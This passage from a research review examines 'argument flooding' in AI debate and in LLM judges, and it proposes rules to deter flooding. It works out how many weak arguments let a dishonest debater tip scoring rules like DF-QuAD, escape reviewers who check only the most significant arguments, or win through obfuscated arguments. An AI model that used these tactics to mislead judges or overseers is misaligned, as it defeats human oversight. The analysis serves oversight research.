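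When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the methods that worked best, the models made more than twenty checkable claims per conversation and shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. But accuracy suffered, and around 30% of those claims were inaccurate. A model told to supply as many facts as possible can easily keep going by inventing some, and few people stop a conversation to look them up.

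One argument may contain several checkable claims, such as five figures, so a count of claims is not a count of arguments. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims by itself. A prompt that asks for more facts can also change an answer's length, tone and subject. No opponent pointed out errors to the participants, so the experiments show how volume can affect people when nobody replies.

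### Do AI judges count?

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) has the most detailed results on the number of arguments. The researchers chose 15 difficult court cases and had four language models write a total of 1,200 submissions for both sides. Then 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning, made about 24,000 decisions between pairs of submissions.

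The side with more arguments won more often under 15 of the 20 judges, but the difference was significant for only eight. Of these, GPT-5-nano with medium reasoning and all four versions of Qwen3 favoured the side with more arguments, while both versions of Gemini 3 Pro and one of GPT-5.1 favoured the side with fewer. The win rate for the side with more arguments ranged from 43% under one Gemini judge to 59% under one Qwen judge.

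The researchers also fitted a model that predicts the odds of winning from the number of arguments. For the Qwen judges, each additional argument multiplied the odds by about 1.4. The MLP-based rule would give the same increase if each supporting argument had a strength of 0.33. If that rate held, ten extra arguments would turn even odds into about 27 to 1. But the advocates averaged only 3.5 to 4.3 arguments per submission, so the data can't show whether the rate holds when a debater submits far more.

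The researchers let each advocate decide how many arguments to write, and the advocates also differed in style and skill. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the fewest arguments as an advocate and favoured fewer as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the most and, in the fitted model, favoured more. Both may simply have preferred submissions that resembled their own.

Even counting the arguments was difficult. Two research assistants agreed on the number in only one of fifty submissions, because one of them split the text more finely than the other. The researchers settled the differences and used a language model to count the rest, and its counts had a correlation of 0.55 with theirs. Quality was also hard to measure. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of submissions and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. An experiment that varies the number of arguments while holding quality fixed needs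 raters who agree on quality.

The order of the parties affected many of these judges more than the number of arguments did. Reversing it changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge.

Earlier work on chatbots isolated the effect of repetition better. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and inserted the reworded items before the originals, so the longer answers contained nothing new. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude each preferred the longer answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. All three models are long out of date, but the test would be easy to repeat with current judges and with arguments instead of list items.

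Dubois and colleagues measured the effect of length alone in 2024. In a popular benchmark where GPT-4 compared answers with those of a reference model, the reference model's own win rate rose from 50% to 64% when it was told to be more verbose and fell to 23% when it was told to be concise.

### Long debates and whole speeches

A judge may also handle a long debate badly without preferring the side that wrote more. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the text of debates and asked them to rank the arguments. They compared these rankings with the ones that QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, computed from the full argument graph with a base score of 0.5 for every argument.

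With plain instructions, the average correlation was 0.11 on a set of short online debates. It rose to 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. In debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the same method reached 0.43 on an act with 11 arguments, but 0.33 on an act with 39 and 0.28 on an act with 33. Shuffling the arguments while keeping their links intact lowered the correlation for Llama 3 70B from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model evidently used the order of the conversation to work out which arguments answered which.

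Under plain instructions, the models' rankings also correlated better with QuAD's for short arguments than for most longer ones, but this doesn't mean that the models preferred either kind. Agreement with QuAD isn't the same as good judgement about floods. Like DF-QuAD, QuAD lets many weak supporters build up a high total, so a judge who sensibly ignored them would score lower on this test.

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, used human ratings as their standard instead. They had 631 opening speeches of about 600 words, each scored by 15 people, and asked 23 models to score the same speeches from 1 to 5. Several large models agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. Strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written ones. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language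 model, an average score of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average.

Some of the speeches came from programs that strung together separate arguments by human writers, so they roughly resemble a flood of arguments written as prose. But Sternlicht and colleagues did not vary how many arguments a speech contained. A single score for a whole speech also can't show whether the judge rewarded its best argument, the number of arguments or how they fit together.

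The table shows how far the main studies separate number from quality and length.

| Study | Did the researchers vary the number? | Did they hold quality fixed? | Did they hold length fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and Cacioppo | Yes, three or nine arguments | Yes, with separate strong and weak sets | No |
| Catapano, coffee experiment | Yes, three or nine reasons | On average, through random selection | No |
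| Hackenburg and colleagues | Only indirectly, through prompts and training | No | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes, by repeating list items in new words | Yes, as nothing new was added | No |
| *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* | No, advocates chose it | No | No |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | No | No | Roughly |

None of these studies varies the number of arguments while holding both their quality and the total length fixed. An experimenter could do so by padding the shorter cases with neutral background text, so that a judge reads the same number of words whether a side makes one argument or a hundred. AI judges would make this experiment cheap to run, though a result for one model might not hold for another.

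### Whom does debate correct?

An oversight debate has two sides and usually a length limit, which protects the judge from most of these problems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human and AI judges under such conditions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated an unfamiliar technology, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic.

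Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so more than four in ten still chose the wrong answer after reading both sides. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and the person could ask it questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The improvement seems to have come from having an opponent, which suggests caution about applying Hackenburg and colleagues' results to debates.

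AI judges without special instructions started with accuracy of around 85% or higher in most cases, so they had fewer errors to correct. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief. Among these, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. A judge that refuses to change its answer may just be following its instructions, so it may be a poor substitute for a person who is sincerely mistaken.

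Both debaters wrote at the same time in each round. In an earlier experiment where debaters took turns, Carro, Mester and colleagues (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025) found that an AI judge favoured whoever wrote second, so equal length limits don't guarantee equal chances.

The 2026 experiments did not vary the number of arguments, but they did show that judges changed their answers more often when they were outnumbered by other judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the rules required them to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges with the right answer gave it up more often than minority judges with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in panels of seven that mixed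 different models, where 11% of minority judges who were right gave up their answer and 28% of those who were wrong switched to the correct one.

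## How do systems that score AI-written arguments handle their number?

In several research systems, language models write the arguments and a scoring rule determines the verdict. Most of these systems use DF-QuAD, under which 32 arguments of strength 0.05 outweigh one of strength 0.8, so many weak arguments could in principle decide the outcome. Whether they can in practice depends largely on who sets the number of arguments.

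### One argument on each side

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) introduced Argumentative LLMs, the system that most of the others extend, in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. They wanted verdicts that people could inspect and correct, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. A language model first writes arguments for and against a claim. For each argument, the same model then outputs its confidence that the argument makes a compelling case, which becomes the argument's base score. Finally, DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the system returns "true" if the result is above 0.5. They chose that threshold because it suited the task and did not tune it.

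One example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, has a base score of 0.85, and the attacking argument has 0.70. The claim's final score is 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, an initial score of 0.5 would have produced only 0.575, and a final score of 0.75 requires an initial score of about 0.71. The model's initial score for the claim therefore contributed more to the final score than the two arguments did.

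The design allows graphs of any width, but in the experiments each claim has at most one attacker and one supporter. In the deeper version, that attacker and supporter each have one attacker and one supporter of their own, which makes six arguments in total. These limits rule out flooding and make the choice of scoring rule almost irrelevant in the shallow version. If the claim starts at 0.5, DF-QuAD, quadratic energy, the Euler-based rule and the MLP-based rule all put it above 0.5 exactly when the supporter has a higher base score than the attacker.

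*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) tested the system with three small models on 500 claims from each of the original datasets. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical examinations. When the models rated the arguments directly, going from two arguments to six raised accuracy in six of eighteen comparisons, lowered it in eleven and left it unchanged in one. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.0 percentage points to a gain of 4.4.

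*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application and lets users control the number of arguments. A user can request up to four attackers and an equal number of supporters per argument, and can choose between DF-QuAD, the Euler-based rule and quadratic energy. The user can then add more arguments to either side and adjust any base score with a slider. Dejl and colleagues included these controls so people could correct the system's mistakes, but a user who wants a particular verdict can also use them to flood the graph.

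### When the models choose the number

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines arguments from three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. Each model writes up to three arguments about the claim and decides how many of them support it. The claim can have up to nine direct attackers and supporters in total, and a graph with a second layer can have up to 36 arguments. GPT-4o-mini rates the arguments, and DF-QuAD computes the verdict.

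Llama and Phi are prompted to give mostly supporting arguments if they judge the claim true, and mostly attacking ones if they judge it false. The number of arguments on each side therefore partly reflects the verdict each model would have given. This is useful information when the models are honest, and it affects the DF-QuAD score.

The table compares how accurate the versions with a single layer of arguments are on the three datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Ng and colleagues reproduce the original results for Mistral 7B, and Zhou and colleagues provide those for GPT-4o-mini.

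| System | Claim's base score | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative LLMs, Mistral 7B | Fixed at 0.5 | 65% | 58% | 50% |
| Argumentative LLMs, Mistral 7B | Rated by the model | 76% | 62% | 53% |
| Argumentative LLMs, GPT-4o-mini | Fixed at 0.5 | 74.8% | 64.6% | 63.8% |
| Argumentative LLMs, GPT-4o-mini | Rated by the model | 81.6% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| MArgE | Fixed at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
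| MArgE | Rated by GPT-4o-mini | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step, no scoring rule | None | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |

Letting GPT-4o-mini rate the claim itself raised MArgE's accuracy by about 13 points on average, far more than any change to the arguments. Adding a second layer lowered accuracy by 1.2 points when the claim started with a score of 0.5 and raised it by 0.9 when GPT-4o-mini rated the claim.

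Ng and colleagues also tested merging similar arguments from different models, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. The drop is small, but it may mean that a reason several models produced independently deserved the extra weight.

Their comparison of scoring rules shows how much the number of arguments can matter. When the claim started at 0.5, the accuracy of DF-QuAD and quadratic energy differed by at most 1.4 points. When GPT-4o-mini rated the claim, DF-QuAD was 2.8 to 5.8 points more accurate. This is probably because DF-QuAD leaves the claim near its base score when both sides have good arguments, while under quadratic energy the larger side can override that score. For example, if a claim rated 0.75 has two supporters and four attackers, all of strength 0.8, DF-QuAD gives 0.721 and quadratic energy gives 0.211.

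### No fixed limit

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, removed the limit of one argument per side. They prompt Qwen3-8B for as many different arguments as it judges correct and applicable. Each argument attacks or supports the claim directly, and the claim always starts at a strength of 0.5. The verdict is false up to a strength of 1/3, true from 2/3, and uncertain in between. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes another system that uses DF-QuAD and sets no fixed number of attackers and supporters.

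In one version of the 2026 experiments, every argument has a base score of 0.5, so only the number of arguments on each side affects the verdict. Under DF-QuAD, a claim with no attackers then needs one supporter to be judged true, and a claim with one attacker needs three. Once each side has two arguments, the verdict stays uncertain no matter how many more either side adds.

This version was right about 55.5% of a balanced set of 750 claims. On 1,746 real-world claims from a fact-checking dataset called AVeriTeC, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for the three verdicts) was 40.5%. Guessing would give 33.3% on either measure. When Qwen3-8B rated each argument, the figures were 58.5% and 40.6%, so on the real-world claims, using the model's ratings was barely more accurate than counting the arguments.

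Training improved the ratings. Because DF-QuAD is a smooth formula, Freedman and colleagues could trace an error in the verdict back to the base scores and adjust the rating model. The best trained raters reached 67.7% on the first dataset and 47.1% on the second, compared with 63.5% and 45.4% when the same model was asked for a verdict directly. When the researchers retrained the raters with quadratic energy in place of DF-QuAD, the results were better in four of eight comparisons and worse in the other four.

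The third verdict, "uncertain", makes it easier for a flood of weak arguments to cast doubt on a claim but harder for it to refute one. Suppose a claim has one supporter of strength 0.8, which gives the claim a score of 0.9. Thirteen attackers of strength 0.05 are enough to turn the verdict from true to uncertain, whereas it would take 32 to cross a single threshold at 0.5. But no number of attackers can make the verdict false while the supporter keeps its strength, because the claim's score stays above 0.4. A debater who wants a refutation must therefore weaken the supporter first.

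### A tournament before the scoring rule

*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model rates arguments more reliably by comparing them than by scoring each one alone. In its system, a judge model compares each argument for a claim with each argument against it and picks the stronger. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors, turns the results into relative scores. If two arguments have scores θ₁ and θ₂, the chance that the first beats the second is θ₁/(θ₁ + θ₂). The scores of all the arguments under one claim add up to 1.

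The tournament only adjusts the base scores, and DF-QuAD still combines them. In the main version, the new base score is the average of the old one and the relative score. If one supporter and one attacker both start at 0.6 and the supporter wins, the supporter's base score rises to 0.8 and the attacker's falls to 0.3.

The experimenters set the number of arguments and always gave both sides the same number. With one argument per side and Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, ART averaged 69.0% across five models and three datasets, compared with 64.7% for Argumentative LLMs. However, Llama 3.3 70B did better on all three datasets when it answered the question directly.

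Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that more arguments per side improve performance, but their figures give this little support. Going from one argument per side to two raised accuracy in nine of fifteen cases and lowered it in six, and the average change was close to zero. Adding a second layer instead lowered accuracy in all fifteen cases, by 5 to 21 points.

The experiments didn't test unequal sides, but the effect of a flood on the main version can be calculated. Suppose a supporter with a base score of 0.8 faces a hundred attackers with base scores of 0.05 and wins every comparison. Its relative score is 1, so its base score rises to 0.9, while each attacker's falls to 0.025. The hundred attackers still bring the claim down to 0.490, although the tournament raises the number of attackers needed to push it below 0.5 from 32 to 91. Another version uses only the relative scores, so attackers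 that lose every comparison have no effect. That version was slightly less accurate in the experiments.

Both versions depend on the judge making no mistakes. Each attacker meets the supporter only once, so an attacker that wins by mistake has a perfect record. Its Bradley–Terry score then moves towards 1 and the supporter's towards 0, even though the supporter won the other 99 comparisons. In the main version, the claim falls to about 0.22. A judge that is wrong in one comparison in a hundred has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake over the hundred comparisons. Large tournaments also require many comparisons, with 10,000 needed for a hundred arguments on each side.

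### Human debates, cut into pieces by a program

*Have You Been Convinced?* applies a scoring rule to arguments that people wrote in ChangeMyView discussions. It tries to predict whether the person who started each discussion publicly acknowledged a change of mind. One language model splits the text into short units, roughly one per clause, and another identifies which units attack or support others. The 384 usable discussions contain 24,407 units, or about 64 each. "Climate change is real and it threatens our future" counts as two units, so a writer can add units just by writing longer sentences.

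The scoring rule adds up strengths, starting from the opening opinion's base score, and predicts a change of mind if the opinion's strength moves by at least 0.3. Its best result was an AUC of 0.564. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen discussion with a change of mind above one without, so guessing gives 0.5. A simple statistical model did slightly better, at 0.587, using only four features: the number of direct attacks on the opinion, the total number of attacks, the ratio of supports to attacks, and the number of links pointing at the opinion.

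In the failures, the researchers found that large amounts of support outweighed the attacks, however good the attacks were. They had already tripled the weight of each attack to prevent this, with little benefit. Even with tripling, four supporting arguments outweigh one equally strong attack. This can happen without deliberate flooding, since people naturally elaborate on their own views and agree with each other.

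Equal base scores for all units gave the best AUC. Base scores that reflected quality, position in the graph or both gave AUCs between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

| System | Who decides how many arguments there are? | Number in the experiments | Effect of more arguments on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative LLMs | Experimenters | At most one attacker and one supporter per argument | Second layer: −2.0 to +4.4 points |
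| ArgLLM-App | Users | Up to four of each, plus any that users add | Not tested |
| MArgE | Each model, up to a limit | Up to nine about the claim | Second layer: −1.2 or +0.9 points on average |
| Inference-time argumentation | The model | No fixed limit | Not tested |
| ART | Experimenters | One or two of each | Two of each: almost none on average. Second layer: −5 to −21 points |
| *Have You Been Convinced?* | The writers and the program that cuts up the text | About 64 units per discussion | Not tested |

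### When a worthless argument gets 0.1

In almost all of these systems, a model provides the base scores, and the scoring rule treats them as correct. Even a small error in a low base score matters if it is repeated across many arguments. Suppose twenty worthless arguments support a claim that starts at 0.5. With a base score of 0.1 each, their DF-QuAD total is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.878, and the claim rises to 0.939. With a base score of 0.01 each, the total is 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.182, and the claim rises to 0.591. The next table adds the case where the claim also has one good attacker of strength 0.8.

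| Base score of each worthless argument | Claim with 20 of them and no attacker | Claim with 20 of them and one good attacker | Number needed to outweigh the good attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | No number is enough |
| 0.01 | 0.591 | 0.191 | 161 |
| 0.05 | 0.821 | 0.421 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.939 | 0.539 | 16 |

At a base score of 0.1, the twenty worthless arguments defeat the good one. Without an attacker, even a base score of 0.01 is enough to cross a threshold of 0.5, though the system with three verdicts would still return "uncertain".

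Several systems make a score of exactly zero unlikely or impossible. In MArgE, GPT-4o-mini chooses from seven labels, and the lowest, "uncertain", counts as 0.05. Ng and colleagues point to two made-up arguments that received this score and say that such arguments won't have a strong impact. This is true of two, but thirty-two of them together would have a strong impact. The trained raters in inference-time argumentation end in a function whose output can approach but never reach zero.

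The rating prompt in Argumentative LLMs allows 0%, but it also encourages the model to "err on the side of caution" and give moderate probabilities when unsure. This is reasonable advice for a single argument, but it makes a flood of weak arguments much stronger. In the example about Kepler, the attacking argument with a base score of 0.70 begins with the lack of precise historical records, which gives little reason to think that Spain never banned the books. Three arguments with that score have a combined score of 0.973.

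### How good are the base scores?

Zhou and colleagues compared direct rating with three methods that ask a model for several answers and measure how much the answers agree. Direct rating had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, in 25 of 36 settings, and was never significantly worse than the best method. They conclude that direct rating can be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of claims scored 0.7 should be true.

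Their Brier scores are more mixed. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. With direct rating, GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.135 and 0.225. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than 0.25 in seven of twelve settings, and Gemma 2 9B in four of twelve. All three are small models by current standards, and newer ones may do better.

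These figures come from testing the claim's final score, not the base scores of individual arguments. Errors in the two sides' base scores can cancel out when each side has one argument, but not when one side has a hundred.

A further problem with the other three methods is that their base scores are relative. Their raw results do not fit on a scale from 0 to 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted them into twenty equal groups and spread the groups evenly over the scale. If a flood made up the whole batch, about half of its arguments would score above 0.5, even if they were all poor.

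Freedman and colleagues tested how well raters score individual arguments. When GPT-5 wrote arguments in descending order of quality, Qwen3-8B's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.878 with the intended order. When GPT-5 reworded an argument, Qwen3-8B's ratings of the different versions had an average variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of roughly 0.11. A debater could therefore try several wordings and submit the one with the highest rating. Training for consistency and correct order raised the correlation to 0.944 and lowered the variance to 0.005. But the rater with the best accuracy on the first dataset had a rank correlation of only 0.709, so training a rater to produce correct verdicts evidently doesn't always teach it which arguments are better. Neither test measured the score a worthless argument gets, which matters most when a debater submits many weak arguments.

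### Almost no tests with an adversary

The language models in these systems are mostly cooperative. They write arguments for the wrong side because the prompts ask for both sides, but they have no incentive to make the wrong side win. Some are also told to leave out unconvincing arguments. None of the experiments includes a model that writes extra arguments to push the scoring rule towards a chosen verdict.

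Inference-time argumentation comes closest to being able to test whether a model discovers flooding without being told. Freedman and colleagues trained the model that writes the arguments by rewarding it when the DF-QuAD scoring rule returned the correct verdict. This improved accuracy only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.1% on the first dataset and from 40.6% to 42.6% on the second. The test would instead reward the model for a verdict of "true" regardless of the facts, which would train it to exploit the scoring rule.

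Ng and colleagues expect that their rater would give lower scores to an adversarial model's arguments, but they leave this to future work. They did include an adversary in a comparison with ordinary AI debate, where one model defended the correct answer, another opposed it, and GPT-4o-mini judged the transcript without a scoring rule. On TruthfulClaim, accuracy was 82% to 84% when Llama defended the truth against Phi, but 59% to 68% when Phi defended it against Llama. GPT-4o-mini had reached 80% on its own, so a capable opponent of the truth made it considerably less accurate, but the test did not examine the effect of the number of arguments.

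Zhou and colleagues warn that an adversary could also design a rating method that favours a particular agenda and present the result as an impartial verdict. They recommend that anyone who presents such verdicts disclose how they obtained the scores.

Human review may not catch a flood either. Freedman and colleagues suggest that people can oversee very large graphs by checking only the most significant arguments, which existing methods can identify. That works when the verdict depends on a few arguments. But if a claim has one supporter of strength 0.8 and a hundred attackers of strength 0.05, removing any one attacker changes the claim's score by less than 0.0002. A reviewer who looks for the most significant argument will find the supporter, even though the attackers together lowered the claim's score from 0.9 to 0.403.

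## Can the rules of a debate make flooding unprofitable?

Debate rules can discourage flooding before anyone calculates a score. They can cap the number of arguments, charge debaters for each one, or make them forfeit a deposit when an argument fails a check. They can also let a single disputed point decide the whole debate, so that the rest of a flood gains the debater nothing.

### Reports that are quick to write and slow to check

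The curl project shows what can happen without such rules. curl is a free program for transferring data over networks, and from April 2019 its developers paid people who reported security flaws. The scheme produced 87 confirmed flaws and over $100,000 in rewards, according to CoClaw, a website that retraces its history. But by early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had described real flaws. Each report typically took three or four members of the seven-person security team 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At that rate, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real flaw.

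According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg added a form that asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

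False reports then almost disappeared, but the total kept growing. The project reopened its reporting channel in March, and reports soon arrived at about double the 2025 rate, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By October, about ten new reports arrived on some days, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg calls the AI-assisted reports typically accurate, though much too wordy. AI tools also improved during these months, so it is hard to tell how much effect ending the rewards had.

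Accurate reports can overwhelm a team too. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes one email listing 45 security vulnerabilities, sent by an automated scanner that the AI company Anthropic runs and that the curl project had signed up for. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five of the 45, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs, and found one completely wrong. Checking a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer, according to the slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). A penalty for false claims would deter the kind of flood curl faced earlier, which was made up of false reports, but not this later kind, in which the claims were mostly true but minor.

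### How large must a deposit be?

Suppose a debater pays a deposit *D* with every argument and loses it if a check refutes the argument. An argument that stands is worth *g* to the debater, and a checker examines each argument with probability *p*. If an argument is bad and a check always reveals this, the debater's expected gain from it is

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *D*

Flooding becomes unprofitable when the deposit *D* is greater than *g* × (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *g* is the gain and *p* is the fraction of arguments checked. The deposit must exceed nine times the gain if one argument in ten is checked, and 99 times the gain if one in a hundred is checked.

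curl's developers checked every report, so a modest deposit might have been enough. The average reward was about $1,150, and a report with a 5% chance of being right would have earned about $57 on average. If reporters had lost a deposit whenever the developers didn't confirm a flaw, $61 would have wiped out that gain. A careful researcher who was right half the time would still have expected about $545 per report. But under this rule, the people behind the 36 ordinary bugs would have lost their deposits as well, although they had found something useful.

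A flood makes it impossible to check everything. If a judge has time for *k* checks and the debater submits *n* bad arguments, the chance of a check is *k*/*n*, and the deposit must exceed

*g* × (*n* − *k*)/*k*

With ten checks, the deposit must be more than nine times *g* to make a hundred bad arguments unprofitable, and more than 99 times *g* for a thousand. As long as each argument brings the same gain, a flooder can profit despite any fixed deposit by writing enough arguments.

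Cancelling all of a debater's arguments if any one fails a check can deter flooding. If half of the arguments are bad, ten random checks will find no bad ones less than once in a thousand times, however many arguments there are. If only 5% are bad, ten checks will find none of them about 60% of the time. The rule is also harsh on honest debaters when checkers make mistakes. A checker who wrongly rejects 2% of good arguments would cancel 18% of honest submissions after ten checks.

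None of these penalties affects a debater whose weak arguments are all true. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, which would help because a judge could then penalise an overstated weight as well as a falsehood. The penalty has to depend on how overstated the number is. Barnes and Christiano, who tested AI debate's rules with human debaters and judges, give the example in *Debate update* of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. A dishonest debater says 99.99% and an honest one says 98%. If the prize goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

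They therefore scored debaters with a logarithmic rule, which gives debaters the best average score when they state their real beliefs. The exaggerator scores 0.02 points more than the honest debater when the claim is true and 5.3 points less when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09 points. This works for claims that a judge can eventually settle, but there is no comparable way to settle whether an argument deserved a strength of 0.05 or 0.01.

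### Fees and caps

A fee for every argument can deter weak arguments without anyone having to check them. Suppose a debater's reward is proportional to the final strength of a claim that starts at 0.5. Under the MLP-based rule, a single supporter of strength 0.05 raises the claim by 0.0125, and one of strength 0.8 raises it by 0.19. A fee worth 0.02 of strength would therefore deter weak arguments and leave strong ones profitable.

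Under quadratic energy, the first weak supporter raises the claim's strength by 0.00125. Twenty together raise it by 0.25, an average of 0.0125 each, which is ten times as much. A fee slightly above 0.00125 per argument would therefore be far too low. To make adding all twenty unprofitable, the fee has to exceed 0.0125.

If the debater instead wins a fixed prize for getting the claim across a threshold, the fee per argument must exceed the prize divided by the number of arguments needed. Under DF-QuAD, for example, a claim with one supporter of strength 0.8 falls below 0.5 with the thirty-second weak attacker, so a $1,000 prize requires a fee of more than $31.25. If the flooder needs 256 arguments, a fee of about $4 is enough. A scoring rule that forces the flooder to use more arguments therefore allows a lower fee, so honest debaters pay less.

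Among honest debaters, those whose case consists of many small pieces of evidence still pay the most, since they are charged as much per argument as a flooder. The fee also has to rise with the stakes, because $31.25 won't stop somebody who expects to make a million dollars from the verdict.

Barnes and Christiano addressed a related problem in their debates. A debater could keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached a point the judge could settle. To prevent this, they made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which point to discuss next. If neither debater was willing to do this, the debate ended.

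Capping the number of arguments is simpler. If strengths are added up, a cap of fifteen stops arguments of strength 0.05 from matching one of strength 0.8, but it fails if a careless rater scores the weak arguments 0.1 each. A cap also encourages debaters to pack several points into one argument, so it needs a word limit as well.

The curl project now allows each contributor only two open pull requests, which are proposed changes to the program's code. Contributors can submit any number over time, but only as fast as the developers deal with the earlier ones. The limit doesn't apply to security reports, because the project can't risk turning away a warning about a serious flaw. Instead, since 26 October 2026, people must post security reports of low or medium severity publicly, where anyone can help assess them, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

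On an open website, people can get around a cap by creating new accounts, as they did with curl's bans. In AI debate, the organisers choose both debaters, so they can enforce a cap. A tight cap may also reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it before a weaker judge. Removing the later rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's accuracy, and a single critique provided most of the benefit. The rebuttals might matter more on questions with no checkable solution.

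### Following a single disputed point

In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for every opposing argument they leave unanswered, which rewards making many arguments. Irving and colleagues proposed limiting a debate to a single line of argument, which discourages this. A debater who switches to another line admits defeat, and because exposing one flaw is enough to win, every extra false argument gives the opponent another chance to win.

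Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after twenty steps a single number remains. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime, even though Alice's answer implies a claim about each of the million numbers.

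The rules must also prevent debaters from changing their position partway through. In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, an honest and a dishonest program took turns revealing up to six pixels in total of a handwritten digit to a judge program. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the dishonest one could adapt its lie.

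Human judges may not follow the rule as intended. Irving and colleagues worry that if a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one misleading point, a judge may still believe the convincing one after the opponent exposes the misleading one. The method also assumes that Bob can find the false half, which may be much harder than knowing that the total is wrong.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

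Barnes and Christiano encountered obfuscated arguments when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge product of two primes. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number has prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could find the factors. If the debate moves to one of the claims, the dishonest debater can split its range again, and each smaller claim is more likely to be true.

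Barnes and Christiano also give a method for ordinary questions. The debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports their answer, then does the same with many others. If the answer is wrong, about half of these sub-claims will be false, and the false ones together may be enough to support almost anything.

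The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped had around thirty steps with less than half of it written out. If each of thirty steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 74%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can reliably verify an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to stay correct despite a few flaws.

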